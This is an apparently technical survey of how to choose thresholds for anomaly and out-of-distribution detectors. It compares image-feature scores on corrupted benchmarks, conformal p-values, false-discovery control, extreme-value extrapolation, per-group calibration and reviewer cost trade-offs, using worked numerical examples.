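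The Mahalanobis score tends to flag harmless images that differ from the training images in a feature that hardly varied among them. Suppose the training photographs of cars show every kind of daylight but all come from one camera. Brightness then has a large variance and the camera's colour tint has a small one. A car in deep shade gets a low score, but an ordinary car photographed with a slightly different camera may get a high one.

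The nearest-neighbour score, from 2022, applies the method used on server logs to a network's features:

distance = ‖a − a_(k)‖

Here a_(k) is the *k*-th closest set of features in the reference data. Engineers often first scale every set of features to length 1. As with the rare but recurring server job, the score tends to flag harmless images from groups with fewer than *k* past examples.

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores can rank the same images in opposite orders. For example, a class might contain 900 daytime photographs centred on 0 along some feature and 100 night photographs centred on 10, each group with a variance of 1. The class as a whole then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10. A typical night photograph gets a Mahalanobis score of 9²/10 = 8.1, while an image at 5, which resembles neither group, gets only 4²/10 = 1.6. With *k* = 10, the nearest-neighbour score is higher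 for the image at 5, because it has no close neighbours and the night photograph has many.

### Results on undistorted images

Benchmarks usually report a "false-positive rate" at one threshold, and its meaning depends on which images count as positives. If unfamiliar images are the positives, the usual figure is the share of familiar images flagged by a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. If familiar images are the positives, it is the share of unfamiliar images missed by a detector that flags 5% of familiar ones. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that some papers don't state which images they count as positives.

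Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested all four scores on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with five sets of unfamiliar images. The rates they report are very probably false-alarm rates, because the paper appears to count unfamiliar images as the positives. On one set of about 6,000 unfamiliar images, tested against tens of thousands of familiar ones, the Mahalanobis score's precision averaged 15% across thresholds. Random guessing would have averaged more than 80% if familiar images were the positives.

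| Score | Average AUROC | False-alarm rate, separate threshold for each set | False-alarm rate, one threshold for all sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.82 | 57% | 74% |
| Energy | 0.84 | 50% | 77% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.67 | 72% | 92% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.83 | 49% | 83% |

The last column follows from the results for the individual sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, while a deployed monitor needs a single one. To catch at least 95% of every set, the monitor has to use the lowest of the five thresholds, which has the highest false-alarm rate. The nearest-neighbour score looks best when each set has its own threshold, but falls behind softmax and energy when all five share one. Its false-alarm rate was 17% when catching 95% of close-up textures, but 83% when catching 95% of objects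 from classes similar to ImageNet's own.

No monitor could run at these false-alarm rates. Engineers would choose a higher threshold and accept that it misses more unfamiliar images.

The energy score's AUROC also depended on the network. It was 0.84 with ResNet-50, an older and widely used network, and 0.59 with the newer ConvNeXt-Base. An engineer who replaces the classifier therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the score's formula stays the same.

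Li and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures. Some unfamiliar images have features that overlap with those of familiar ones, because training didn't require the classifier to distinguish them. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.54. In other cases, the useful features exist but irrelevant ones obscure them. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

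### When the lighting, weather or style changes

These tests contain few images that are unfamiliar but harmless. A covariate shift is a change in an image's appearance that leaves its correct label the same. *Full-spectrum* benchmarks add images changed in this way and count them as familiar, so a detector does worse if it gives them high scores. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes versions that count artistic renditions and corrupted photographs of ImageNet's classes as familiar. It also proposes changing the unfamiliar images in the same way, so that style alone does not separate the two groups.

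In a test of this kind, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*) applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and changes in brightness, to both familiar and unfamiliar images at the highest of five strengths. The table gives averages over five unfamiliar sets, with ImageNet as the familiar data. "Error rate" is the paper's FPR95, which could follow either of the two conventions above.

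| Score | AUROC, clean | Error rate, clean | AUROC, corrupted | Error rate, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.87 | 45% | 0.73 | 72% |
| Energy | 0.86 | 38% | 0.76 | 69% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.81 | 79% | 0.26 | 98% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76 | 85% | 0.38 | 96% |

The 72% error rate would make the softmax monitor nearly useless in bad weather, whether it measures false alarms or misses. If it measures false alarms, a monitor that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images also flags 72% of the corrupted familiar ones. If it measures misses, a monitor that flags 5% of the familiar images misses 72% of the unfamiliar ones.

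The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores usually ranked corrupted familiar images above corrupted unfamiliar ones. No threshold can correct that, as with some of the similarity measures for server logs. Lee and colleagues suggest this happens because statistics from the training images no longer match the images the detector receives. The reversal did not happen with a different network and the smaller CIFAR-100 images, where all four scores had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.65 after corruption.

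A monitor may receive clear and distorted images together. When Lee and colleagues mixed clean images with noisy ones, softmax had an AUROC of 0.67 and an error rate of 83%, while energy had an AUROC of 0.77 and an error rate of 72%. Using CLIP, a stronger model trained on images and text, helped but didn't remove the problem. The AUROC of a score similar to softmax fell from 0.96 on clean images to 0.81 on corrupted ones, and its error rate rose from 14% to 63%.

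Lee and colleagues' own detector does much better, with an AUROC of 0.89 and an error rate of 19% on the corrupted ImageNet data. It keeps one running average of the features of images that seem familiar and another for images that seem unfamiliar, then scores each new image by its relative distance to the two. But the main tests used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which makes both averages easy to estimate. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.68 when the researchers mixed all five unfamiliar sets. They report that it can work with only 1% unfamiliar images if its averages stabilise early, though many monitors operate at far lower base rates.

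We can't tell from these results how many foggy but harmless images would exceed a threshold set on clear ones, because the researchers don't report how either group scored against such a threshold. *TASTE* (2026) also found that detection varied substantially with the dataset and the type of corruption, so a single average can hide large differences. An engineer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate separately for each expected change, such as night, rain or a new camera.

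At the highest strength, corruptions cause classifiers to make many more mistakes, so an alert about a foggy image may be justified even though the object in it belongs to a familiar class.

### Should a monitor look for errors or unfamiliarity?

Guérin and colleagues argued in a 2023 AAAI paper that a monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it stops. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. A perfect monitor accepts every input inside that scope and rejects every input outside it, whether or not the input resembles the training data. When the correct labels are known, the scope is unambiguous, unlike the boundary of the training distribution. The scope also depends on the classifier, so the ideal monitor for one network may be wrong for another trained on the same images.

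Their experiments covered 54 test cases, combining three collections of small images, two networks for each, and nine kinds of unfamiliar data (three each of new classes, distortions and adversarial attacks). The perfect OOD detector described earlier missed errors on familiar images, and a substantial share of the predictions it rejected on distorted images were correct. This couldn't happen with new classes, because a classifier can't be right about an object it has no label for.

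They then ranked six real monitors by how well they found unfamiliar images and again by how well they found errors, and the rankings differed. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of training images and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead in finding unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor from an ordinary OOD benchmark could therefore pass over the one that catches the most errors.

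The same argument applies to the reference data. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the features of these images often lay far from the rest of their class. Including them makes the monitor treat such outlying features as normal. Removing them takes almost no extra work, and when Guérin and colleagues did so for a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average detection rate for errors rose slightly, from 75% to 77%. Precision stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

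Unfamiliar inputs are usually flagged because networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data, as Dario and colleagues explain. Guérin and colleagues therefore favor using unfamiliarity as a rough substitute for error, then checking whether it works. The case for flagging is stronger in medicine. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images, that detecting a covariate shift can matter as much as detecting a new kind of object. Hospitals often have too little training data, or too little access to it because of privacy rules, to make a model reliable on every scanner.

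Their benchmarks therefore treat some changes as worth detecting even though the correct labels stay the same. One contains brain scans from a scanner model that the researchers withheld from training, and another contains surgical video obscured by smoke. A classifier might label most of these images correctly, but a hospital has no good evidence of that until someone checks the classifier's accuracy on the new scanner. High confidence is not enough, because networks often assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

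Guérin and colleagues' criterion seems right for deciding whether to reject an individual prediction, but it requires correct labels. A team can collect these for known conditions but not for a scanner it has never used. An unfamiliarity alert is more useful as a reason to collect those labels. If the model proves accurate on the new scanner, further alerts about that scanner are false alarms, and engineers should add the scanner's images to the reference data or raise the threshold.

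A new scanner calls for only one request, but a monitor that scores each image separately might raise thousands of alerts. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead test a batch of images against a clean reference set to detect adversarial attacks. Batches of ten images were enough to detect some attacks. They set the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the batch and reference images together and measuring how large a difference arises by chance, which limits the false-alarm rate on clean batches to a chosen level. This guarantee covers only batches that follow the same distribution as the reference set, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a benign shift may also trigger the test.

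### Tuning a threshold for unknown threats

Guérin and colleagues gave each score its best threshold and left open how a team would find it in practice. Several of the same researchers then studied that question. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, used the same image collections, networks and nine kinds of unfamiliar data, which they call threats, with four monitors: softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box. The monitor's task was to reject wrong predictions. In each test, they evaluated the threshold on familiar images and one target threat, after tuning it on one of four sets of separate images:

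| Images used for tuning | What the team knows in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar images only | Nothing about threats |
| Familiar images and the target threat | The threat it will meet |
| Familiar images and the eight other threats | Only threats it will not meet |
| Familiar images and all nine threats | The right threat, among many others |

They first chose the threshold that maximised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. In 116 of 864 experiments this produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image, because many of the tuning sets contained far more errors than correct predictions or the reverse. They tried two remedies. One was to repeat examples from the smaller group until the two were roughly balanced. The other was to maximise the g-mean instead:

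g-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The false-alarm rate here is the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects. The monitor generally caught more errors with the balanced F1 measure, but it raised fewer false alarms with the g-mean.

Tuning with the target threat worked best, as expected, but after adding the eight other threats, the results were not significantly different from those without the target threat. For a team that doesn't know what threat it will face, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone and maximising the g-mean. This gave better g-means on the test images than the best use of the eight other threats, with no significant difference in F1.

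They suggest that unrelated threats spread the scores too widely. Some threats barely change an image but cause errors, so those errors get low scores. Others change the image visibly without causing errors, so those correct predictions get high scores. In one example with the Mahalanobis score, maximising F1 favoured catching the low-scoring errors, which set the threshold too low. Maximising the g-mean favoured accepting the high-scoring correct predictions, which set it too high.

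Those high-scoring correct predictions are benign novelty. Dang and colleagues counted the higher threshold as a failure because each test contained only one threat, so most of the benign variation in the tuning set did not appear in it. A camera used in rain, glare and darkness might need the higher threshold. Their experiments are a good argument against adding arbitrary distortions to the tuning data, but a weaker one against adding harmless changes that the team expects to see.

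The g-mean also does not depend on the base rate. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a higher one catches 60% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Their g-means are 0.85 and 0.77, so maximizing the g-mean selects the first. But if one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, only 0.4% of alerts at the first threshold flag actual errors, compared with 5.7% at the second. A team with few reviewers would probably prefer the second, even though it misses 40% of errors.

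Many papers use a simpler rule, setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. Dang and colleagues found that tuning for the g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean results than this rule, but the rule gave higher precision and fewer false alarms. The rule also needs only the scores of correct predictions, whereas even the "familiar images only" method needs examples of the classifier's mistakes to weigh missed errors against false alarms. A team can adjust the 95% to suit the number of alerts its reviewers can handle.

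## Conformal outlier tests: thresholds set from benign data alone

The threshold in the image tests, which accepts 95% of correct predictions, is one case of a more general quantile rule. To flag a share α of benign inputs, a team runs the detector on benign calibration data and sets the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the scores, so that a share α of the scores exceed it. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works for both server logs and images.

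### From a rank to a limit on false alarms

A conformal outlier test is a version of the quantile rule that comes with a proof. It turns a new input's score *s* into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *s*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of calibration inputs. With 999 of them, a new input that outscores them all gets a p-value of 1/1,000, and one that scores in the middle gets about 0.5. The monitor flags an input if its p-value is at most α. For α = 1%, it flags every input that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

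The proof assumes only that the calibration inputs and the new benign input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new input is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1, counting from the highest score. Its p-value is its rank divided by *n* + 1, so the p-value is at most α only when the rank is at most α(*n* + 1). The probability of that is α(*n* + 1), rounded down, divided by *n* + 1, which is never more than α. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they never make false alarms more likely.

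This argument holds regardless of how the detector works or how its scores are distributed, provided the detector is fixed before it scores the calibration data. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that several detectors in a widely used software library fail this condition because they don't score inputs with a fixed function after training. A nearest-neighbour detector meets it if its reference data exclude the calibration inputs. Including those inputs makes the threshold too low.

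The proof covers only false alarms. A detector that scored inputs at random would meet the same guarantee, flagging 1% of benign inputs and 1% of harmful ones.

### The guarantee for one calibration set

The 1% limit holds only on average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. A team usually has one set and may use it for months. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring inputs, the threshold will be too low until someone replaces the set.

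Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, examined how much this matters. (They give unusual inputs low scores, so the description here reverses their scale.) Write ℓ for α(*n* + 1), rounded down. If the scores are continuous, the false-alarm rate of a particular calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, whatever the detector. The table shows what this implies for a few sample sizes:

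| Calibration inputs | Intended false-alarm rate | Rate that one team in ten will exceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 999 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 9,999 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

For a service with a million inputs a day, the difference between 1% and 1.4% is about 4,000 extra false alarms daily. The relative error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of *n*α, the number of calibration inputs expected above the threshold, so strict thresholds need a lot of data. In the earlier example of such a service, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half the alerts to be justified. A conformal test can't flag anything at that level with fewer than 10,999 calibration inputs, and keeping the typical error to 10% would take about 1.1 million.

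A team that wants to be 90% sure of keeping its false-alarm rate below 1% can choose a stricter threshold. Based on the Beta distribution, a team with 999 calibration inputs would flag only inputs above the sixth-highest calibration score, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.6%. This works for a single α chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also developed corrections that hold for every α at once, so a team can look at the scores before choosing a threshold. With one of these corrections, a team with a 1% limit would flag only inputs above roughly the fourth-highest calibration score. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the same correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

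### Limiting the share of wasted alerts

Limiting the false-alarm rate does not limit the share of alerts that are false. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, where a batch with no alerts counts as zero. It's close to one minus precision when alerts are plentiful.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, introduced in 1995, is the standard way to control the false discovery rate. Suppose a batch contains *m* inputs, nearly all benign. About *m·t* of them should have p-values at or below a cutoff *t* by chance. If *k* inputs have p-values that low, the fraction that are false alarms is roughly *m·t/k*. The procedure chooses the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below a target *q*. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq/m*, and flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values.

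The original proof assumed independent p-values, which conformal p-values are not. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that every test in a batch uses the same calibration scores, so an unlucky calibration set makes all the p-values too small together. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average, because it tolerates this kind of positive dependence.

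Other methods can raise too many false alarms when p-values are dependent. Fisher's method, a common test of whether a batch contains any outliers, adds up the logarithms of the p-values as if they were independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set.

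They also tested the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on seven public data sets. Their detector was an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. They calibrated it on about 1,100 to 2,000 benign inputs, set the target at 20%, and repeated the experiment with different random divisions of the data. The "corrected" columns use p-values adjusted to be valid for at least 90% of calibration sets.

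| Data set | False discovery rate, average | Rate that one run in ten exceeded | Detection rate | Rate that one run in ten exceeded, corrected | Detection rate, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit-card fraud | 19% | 23% | 68% | 20% | 61% |
| Network intrusions | 19% | 23% | 75% | 17% | 68% |
| Shuttle | 20% | 23% | 98% | 20% | 98% |
| Digits | 20% | 27% | 42% | 17% | 10% |
| Mammography | 19% | 29% | 18% | 17% | 6% |
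| Forest cover | 10% | 30% | 1% | 15% | 1% |

The average stayed close to or below 20% every time, as the theory predicts. The correction also worked as intended, but its effect on the number of detections varied widely. It made almost no difference on the shuttle data, where the detector separates the outliers well, but removed three-quarters of the detections on the digits. On the seventh data set, ALOI, the detector found almost nothing with either method. The low average for forest cover probably doesn't reflect good performance either, since runs without any alerts count as zero.

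Detection improved when outliers arrived together. Bates and colleagues divided the test data into batches of ten, some containing several outliers, and tested whole batches instead of single inputs. In the digits data, the corrected method found 81% of the batches containing outliers, even with a stricter target of 10%. Batch testing suits attacks that produce a burst of odd inputs, though reviewers still have to find the malicious inputs within each batch.

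*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the share of alerts that are false alarms. These limits hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so a team can look at several possible alert lists and choose one without losing the guarantee.

### How sample size limits the procedure

In these experiments, one in ten test inputs was an outlier. In the full credit-card data, only about one in 580 transactions is fraudulent, so a batch of 2,000 would contain three or four frauds. With 2,000 calibration inputs and a 20% target, the basic Benjamini–Hochberg procedure couldn't flag anything unless at least five transactions outscored the whole calibration set, so even a perfect detector would usually produce no alerts.

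The problem gets worse as batches grow. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be smaller than 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 with a 10% target, the procedure flags *k* inputs only if all of their p-values are at most *k*/100,000, so it can flag inputs at the minimum p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. About ten benign inputs would reach that minimum by chance, so about 90 real outliers would have to reach it too. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, the batch contains only one, and the monitor will almost never raise an alert. With the corrected minimum of 0.0046, the procedure would need about 460 inputs at the minimum instead of 100.

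Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) call this problem resolution collapse in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*. Flagging *k* inputs requires *n* + 1 to be at least *m*/(*qk*). The team needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs to flag ten of the 10,000, and at least 99,999 to flag one.

Raising no alerts is still a reasonable result with 999 calibration inputs. Even at the strictest threshold they allow, one real alert would come with about ten false ones, so the false discovery rate would be far above 10%.

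Splitting the 10,000 inputs into 100 batches of 100 lets a single extreme input trigger an alert, since 10%/100 is exactly 0.001, but most of the alerts a reviewer sees would be false. In a batch with no outliers, every alert is false, and the procedure raises at least one in about 10% of such batches. The team would therefore get false alarms in about ten batches and a justified alert in at most one. Each batch still meets the 10% target because the target limits an average that includes the many batches without alerts. The same problem arises when a team runs the test on a new batch every hour.

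Collecting more benign data is the safest solution. Another is to replace the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the calibration scores, which allows p-values below 1/(*n* + 1). Hennhöfer and Preisach report that this produced detections where the rank-based test found none. But these p-values lose their exact guarantee and are only approximately valid in large samples.

### Extrapolating beyond the highest calibration score

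Extreme-value theory can be used to fit only the upper tail of the curve, which is the part that matters here. Statisticians used it to set dike heights in the Netherlands after the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there. The engineers wanted a height that waves would exceed extremely rarely, and they could not find it by counting past waves. Counting also fails for a monitor with 1,000 calibration scores and a target of one false alarm in 10,000, because there are too few scores to show how often such a rare one occurs.

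Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turned this theory into an algorithm called SPOT. It first picks a preliminary threshold *t*, usually the 98% quantile of the calibration scores. It then takes the *N* scores above *t*, subtracts *t* from each, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the differences. This distribution has two parameters: σ sets its scale, and γ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If γ is negative the scores have an upper limit, if it is zero the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is positive very high scores are more common. The final threshold, which a share α of future scores should exceed, is

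z = *t* + (σ/γ) · ((α*n*/*N*)^(−γ) − 1)

As γ approaches zero, this becomes *t* − σ log(α*n*/*N*).

The formula relies on a theorem that scores above a high enough threshold approximately follow this shape for a wide range of distributions. The algorithm also assumes that scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution. With these assumptions, 1,000 observations can support a claim about a one-in-10,000 event, which the conformal test can't do with so few observations.

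The answer can depend heavily on γ. Suppose *n* = 1,000, *t* = 10 and σ = 1, with 20 scores above *t*, and the team wants one false alarm in 10,000:

| Estimated γ | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 19.4 |

With only 20 scores to fit, an error of 0.2 in γ is typical. If the true value is 0.2 and the team uses 0, its threshold of 15.3 will produce about five times as many false alarms as intended. If the true value is −0.2, no benign input can reach 15.3, and the threshold will miss attacks that score between 13.3 and 15.3.

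Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on recorded network traffic from two consecutive days in August 2012. They measured the share of packets that request a new connection in each 50-millisecond window, since attackers send many of these when they scan a network for weaknesses. They used the last 1,000 windows of the first day for calibration and set α at one in 10,000. On the second day, flagging every flow of traffic in a suspicious window caught 86% of the malicious flows, with a false-positive rate below 4%. This rate can be higher than α because α applies to windows rather than flows, and a window that contains an attack may also contain many harmless flows.

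Values of α between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 all gave a high detection rate with few false positives. This is encouraging for a team unsure which value to choose, but the result comes from a single measurement on one day, and the threshold barely changed because that measurement was stable.

Engineers still use the method, sometimes more cautiously. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a curve to the top 2% of scores and aims for a 1% tail. It requires at least 30 scores in that top 2%, which means a calibration window of about 1,500. The 1% point lies within the range of the observed scores, so the fitted curve mostly smooths the quantile rule and extrapolates little.

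### A harmless input missing from the calibration data

All these methods assume that future benign inputs will resemble the calibration data, but novel ones by definition do not. Suppose a chatbot's 999 calibration messages are all in English, and schools in Wales then start using the service. Welsh messages make up 2% of traffic, and each scores higher than any English calibration message, so each gets a p-value of 0.001. The 1% threshold flags all the Welsh messages and 1% of the English ones, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 3%.

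The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does even worse. A batch of 10,000 messages contains 200 in Welsh, which exceeds the minimum of 100 that previously prevented any alerts. So many small p-values also raise the cutoff from 0.001 to about 0.002, which doubles the number of English messages flagged. Reviewers get about 220 alerts, all of which may be harmless, even though the team set a target false discovery rate of 10%.

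The theorem still holds, because Bates and colleagues define an outlier as any input drawn from a different distribution than the calibration data. The 200 Welsh messages therefore count as correct detections, and a false discovery rate of 10% does not guarantee that 90% of alerts show harmful inputs.

An extreme-value threshold has no better basis for handling these messages, because it extrapolates from the tail of English scores, which contains no information about how high Welsh scores will be. The problem is also hard to notice in advance. If a harmless kind of input makes up one in 10,000 messages, a calibration set of 1,000 will contain no example of it about 90% of the time, and the tail will then look smooth.

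The guarantee can also fail when the proportions of inputs change, even if no new kind of input appears. Suppose messages containing program code make up 1% of the calibration data, and the threshold flags 40% of them and 0.6% of everything else, which gives the intended 1% overall. If code grows to 10% of traffic, the false-alarm rate rises to about 4.5%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the worst case, in which all the new inputs come from the group with the highest scores. In this example, that would raise the rate to 40%. A team can find out how common such shifts are only by measuring its own traffic.

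Even without any shift, some kinds of benign input can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the average. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which applies conformal tests to the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, reports that at a 5% threshold the false-alarm rate among the most unusual-looking benign spectra was closer to 25%. An average of 5% would produce a rate of 25% in the highest-scoring fifth of benign inputs if all the false alarms fell in that fifth.

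### Adding harmless inputs to the calibration data

Adding the new kind of input to the calibration data only partly solves the problem. If the team adds 20 Welsh messages to its 999 English ones, roughly matching their 2% share of traffic, the overall false-alarm rate returns to about 1%. The twenty highest calibration scores are now all Welsh, so the threshold is the tenth-highest Welsh score. The monitor still flags about half of all Welsh messages and hardly any English ones. It is also less sensitive to attacks in English, which now have to look stranger than half of the Welsh messages to be flagged.

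Adding 200 Welsh messages would cut the share of Welsh messages that trigger an alert to about 6%, but it would also raise the threshold further, so more attacks would fall below it. The number of added examples therefore affects detection as well as false alarms. A team that adds every unusual but harmless input it can find may end up with a monitor that rarely triggers an alert.

The new examples also have to be benign. If the 20 added messages were attacks that scored above everything else, the monitor would, by the same calculation, miss about half of similar attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in the calibration data usually make the test too conservative, because a good detector gives them high scores. The test then raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer real outliers, so a team that tracks only its false-alarm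 rate would see an improvement. If the outliers in the calibration data score lower than benign inputs, false alarms can increase instead.

If the proportions of different kinds of messages change, a team can reweight the calibration data instead of collecting more. If code grows from 1% to 10% of messages, each calibration message with code counts ten times and every other message counts about 0.9 times. The p-value then uses the total weight of the higher-scoring messages instead of their number. Reweighting corrects the average false-alarm rate if the weights are right, but it reduces precision. With 1,000 calibration messages, ten of them containing code, the weighted set is about as informative as 550 equally weighted messages. A new message with code can't get a p-value below about 0.01, even if it outscores every calibration message.

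Weights also undermine the proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, constructed a case with 80 calibration inputs and eight tests in which a 10% target gave a false discovery rate of 11.4%. The excess is small, and the case needed weights that differed by a factor of 137. For most monitors, errors in estimating the weights will probably matter more. Weights also can't help with the Welsh messages, because the calibration data contains none. Hennhöfer and colleagues give the general condition that any input that can occur in use must also have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data.

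### Separate thresholds for each group

The alternative is to give each group its own threshold, so that each message is compared only with calibration messages in its own language. Papers often call this Mondrian calibration. The earlier proof then applies within each group, so a 1% setting means at most 1% false alarms on average in each language. English attacks no longer have to score higher than harmless Welsh messages to be flagged.

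*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows that a shared threshold can hide large differences between groups of inputs. It divides background events, the physics equivalent of benign inputs, into six groups. With correct calibration, the average p-value in each group should be 0.5. When all six groups shared one calibration set, the averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.66, so the test was too lenient on groups with high averages and too quick to flag those with low ones. Calibrating each group separately brought every average to 0.5.

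Each group needs enough calibration data of its own. With 20 Welsh calibration messages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a 1% threshold would never flag a Welsh message, however dangerous. The team needs at least 99 examples per group to flag anything at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. If a harmless kind of message arrives ten times a day, collecting 99 takes about ten days, and someone has to check each one.

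*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), which studies predictions about groups of survey respondents, proposes moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the shared one, and further when the group has less data. For example, if the shared threshold is 15, the Welsh threshold is 30, and the Welsh data get a weight of one-sixth, the blended threshold is 17.5. This avoids extreme thresholds based on a few messages, but the exact limit no longer holds for the group, and in this example most Welsh messages might still trigger an alert.

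The choice of groups matters as much as their size. Language, server role or camera model can work, since the monitor can determine them without knowing whether an input is harmful. But attackers may choose their group. If the threshold for Welsh is much higher than for other languages on the same scale, someone could translate a harmful request into Welsh to avoid an alert. A team should therefore test the detection rate within each group, which requires examples of attacks even though setting the conformal thresholds does not.

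Separate thresholds also can't help with the first Welsh message. Until the team creates a Welsh group, the monitor has to treat that message as English or as something unknown. To create one, someone has to notice what the alerts have in common, decide the messages are harmless, and save enough of them to calibrate a new threshold.

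## Thresholds corrected by human reviewers

When a reviewer decides whether a flagged message is harmful, the team can use that decision as a label to correct its threshold. Conformal tests limit how often a monitor flags benign inputs. Labels also let the team estimate how likely an input with a given score is to be harmful. But each label takes a person's time, so the team first has to decide which inputs are worth reading.

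### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs *c*, a missed harmful input costs *L*, and reviewers always recognise harm. If an input is harmful with probability *q*, leaving it unread costs *qL* on average. Reading it costs *c*, so the team should review the input when *qL* is greater than *c*, or

*q* > *c* / *L*

If a review costs $5 (*c*) and a miss costs $1,000 (*L*), reviewers should read every input with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful. If they recognise only a share *r* of the harmful inputs they read, a review prevents less damage and the cutoff rises to *c*/(*rL*).

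To apply the rule, the team has to turn scores into probabilities, which it can estimate from past labels. Here is a hypothetical chatbot that receives 100,000 messages a day:

| Score | Messages per day | Harmful messages | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 10 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 to 9 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 7 to 8 | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| 6 to 7 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Below 6 | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% |

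The cost rule sets the threshold at 7. At that level, reviewers read 2,000 messages a day for $10,000 and find 55 of the 72 harmful ones. The threshold can be right even though only 2.75% of the alerts are justified, because the right level depends on the probability of harm just above and just below it. If the threshold were lowered to 6, reviewers would read 8,000 more messages and find eight more harmful ones, at $5,000 each.

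The weak point is *L*, which is often a guess. If a miss costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, the cutoff falls to 0.05% and reviewers should read 10,000 messages a day.

Some systems can also block an input without human review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe how social platforms usually remove posts above a high threshold automatically and send those between that threshold and a lower one to reviewers. If wrongly blocking a message costs $100, a $5 review isn't worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 95%. Monitors for rare harms seldom produce probabilities that high.

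### Reading until time runs out

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers, regardless of how many the cost rule would justify. The reviewers can sort inputs by score and read from the top until their time runs out. The threshold is then the score of the last input they can read. If the team above can read 500 messages a day, its threshold is 8 and it finds 40 of the 72 harmful messages. The next message has a 1% chance of being harmful, so reading it would cost $5 and prevent an average loss of $10. A manager can compare the two rules in this way to decide whether another reviewer would save more money than they cost.

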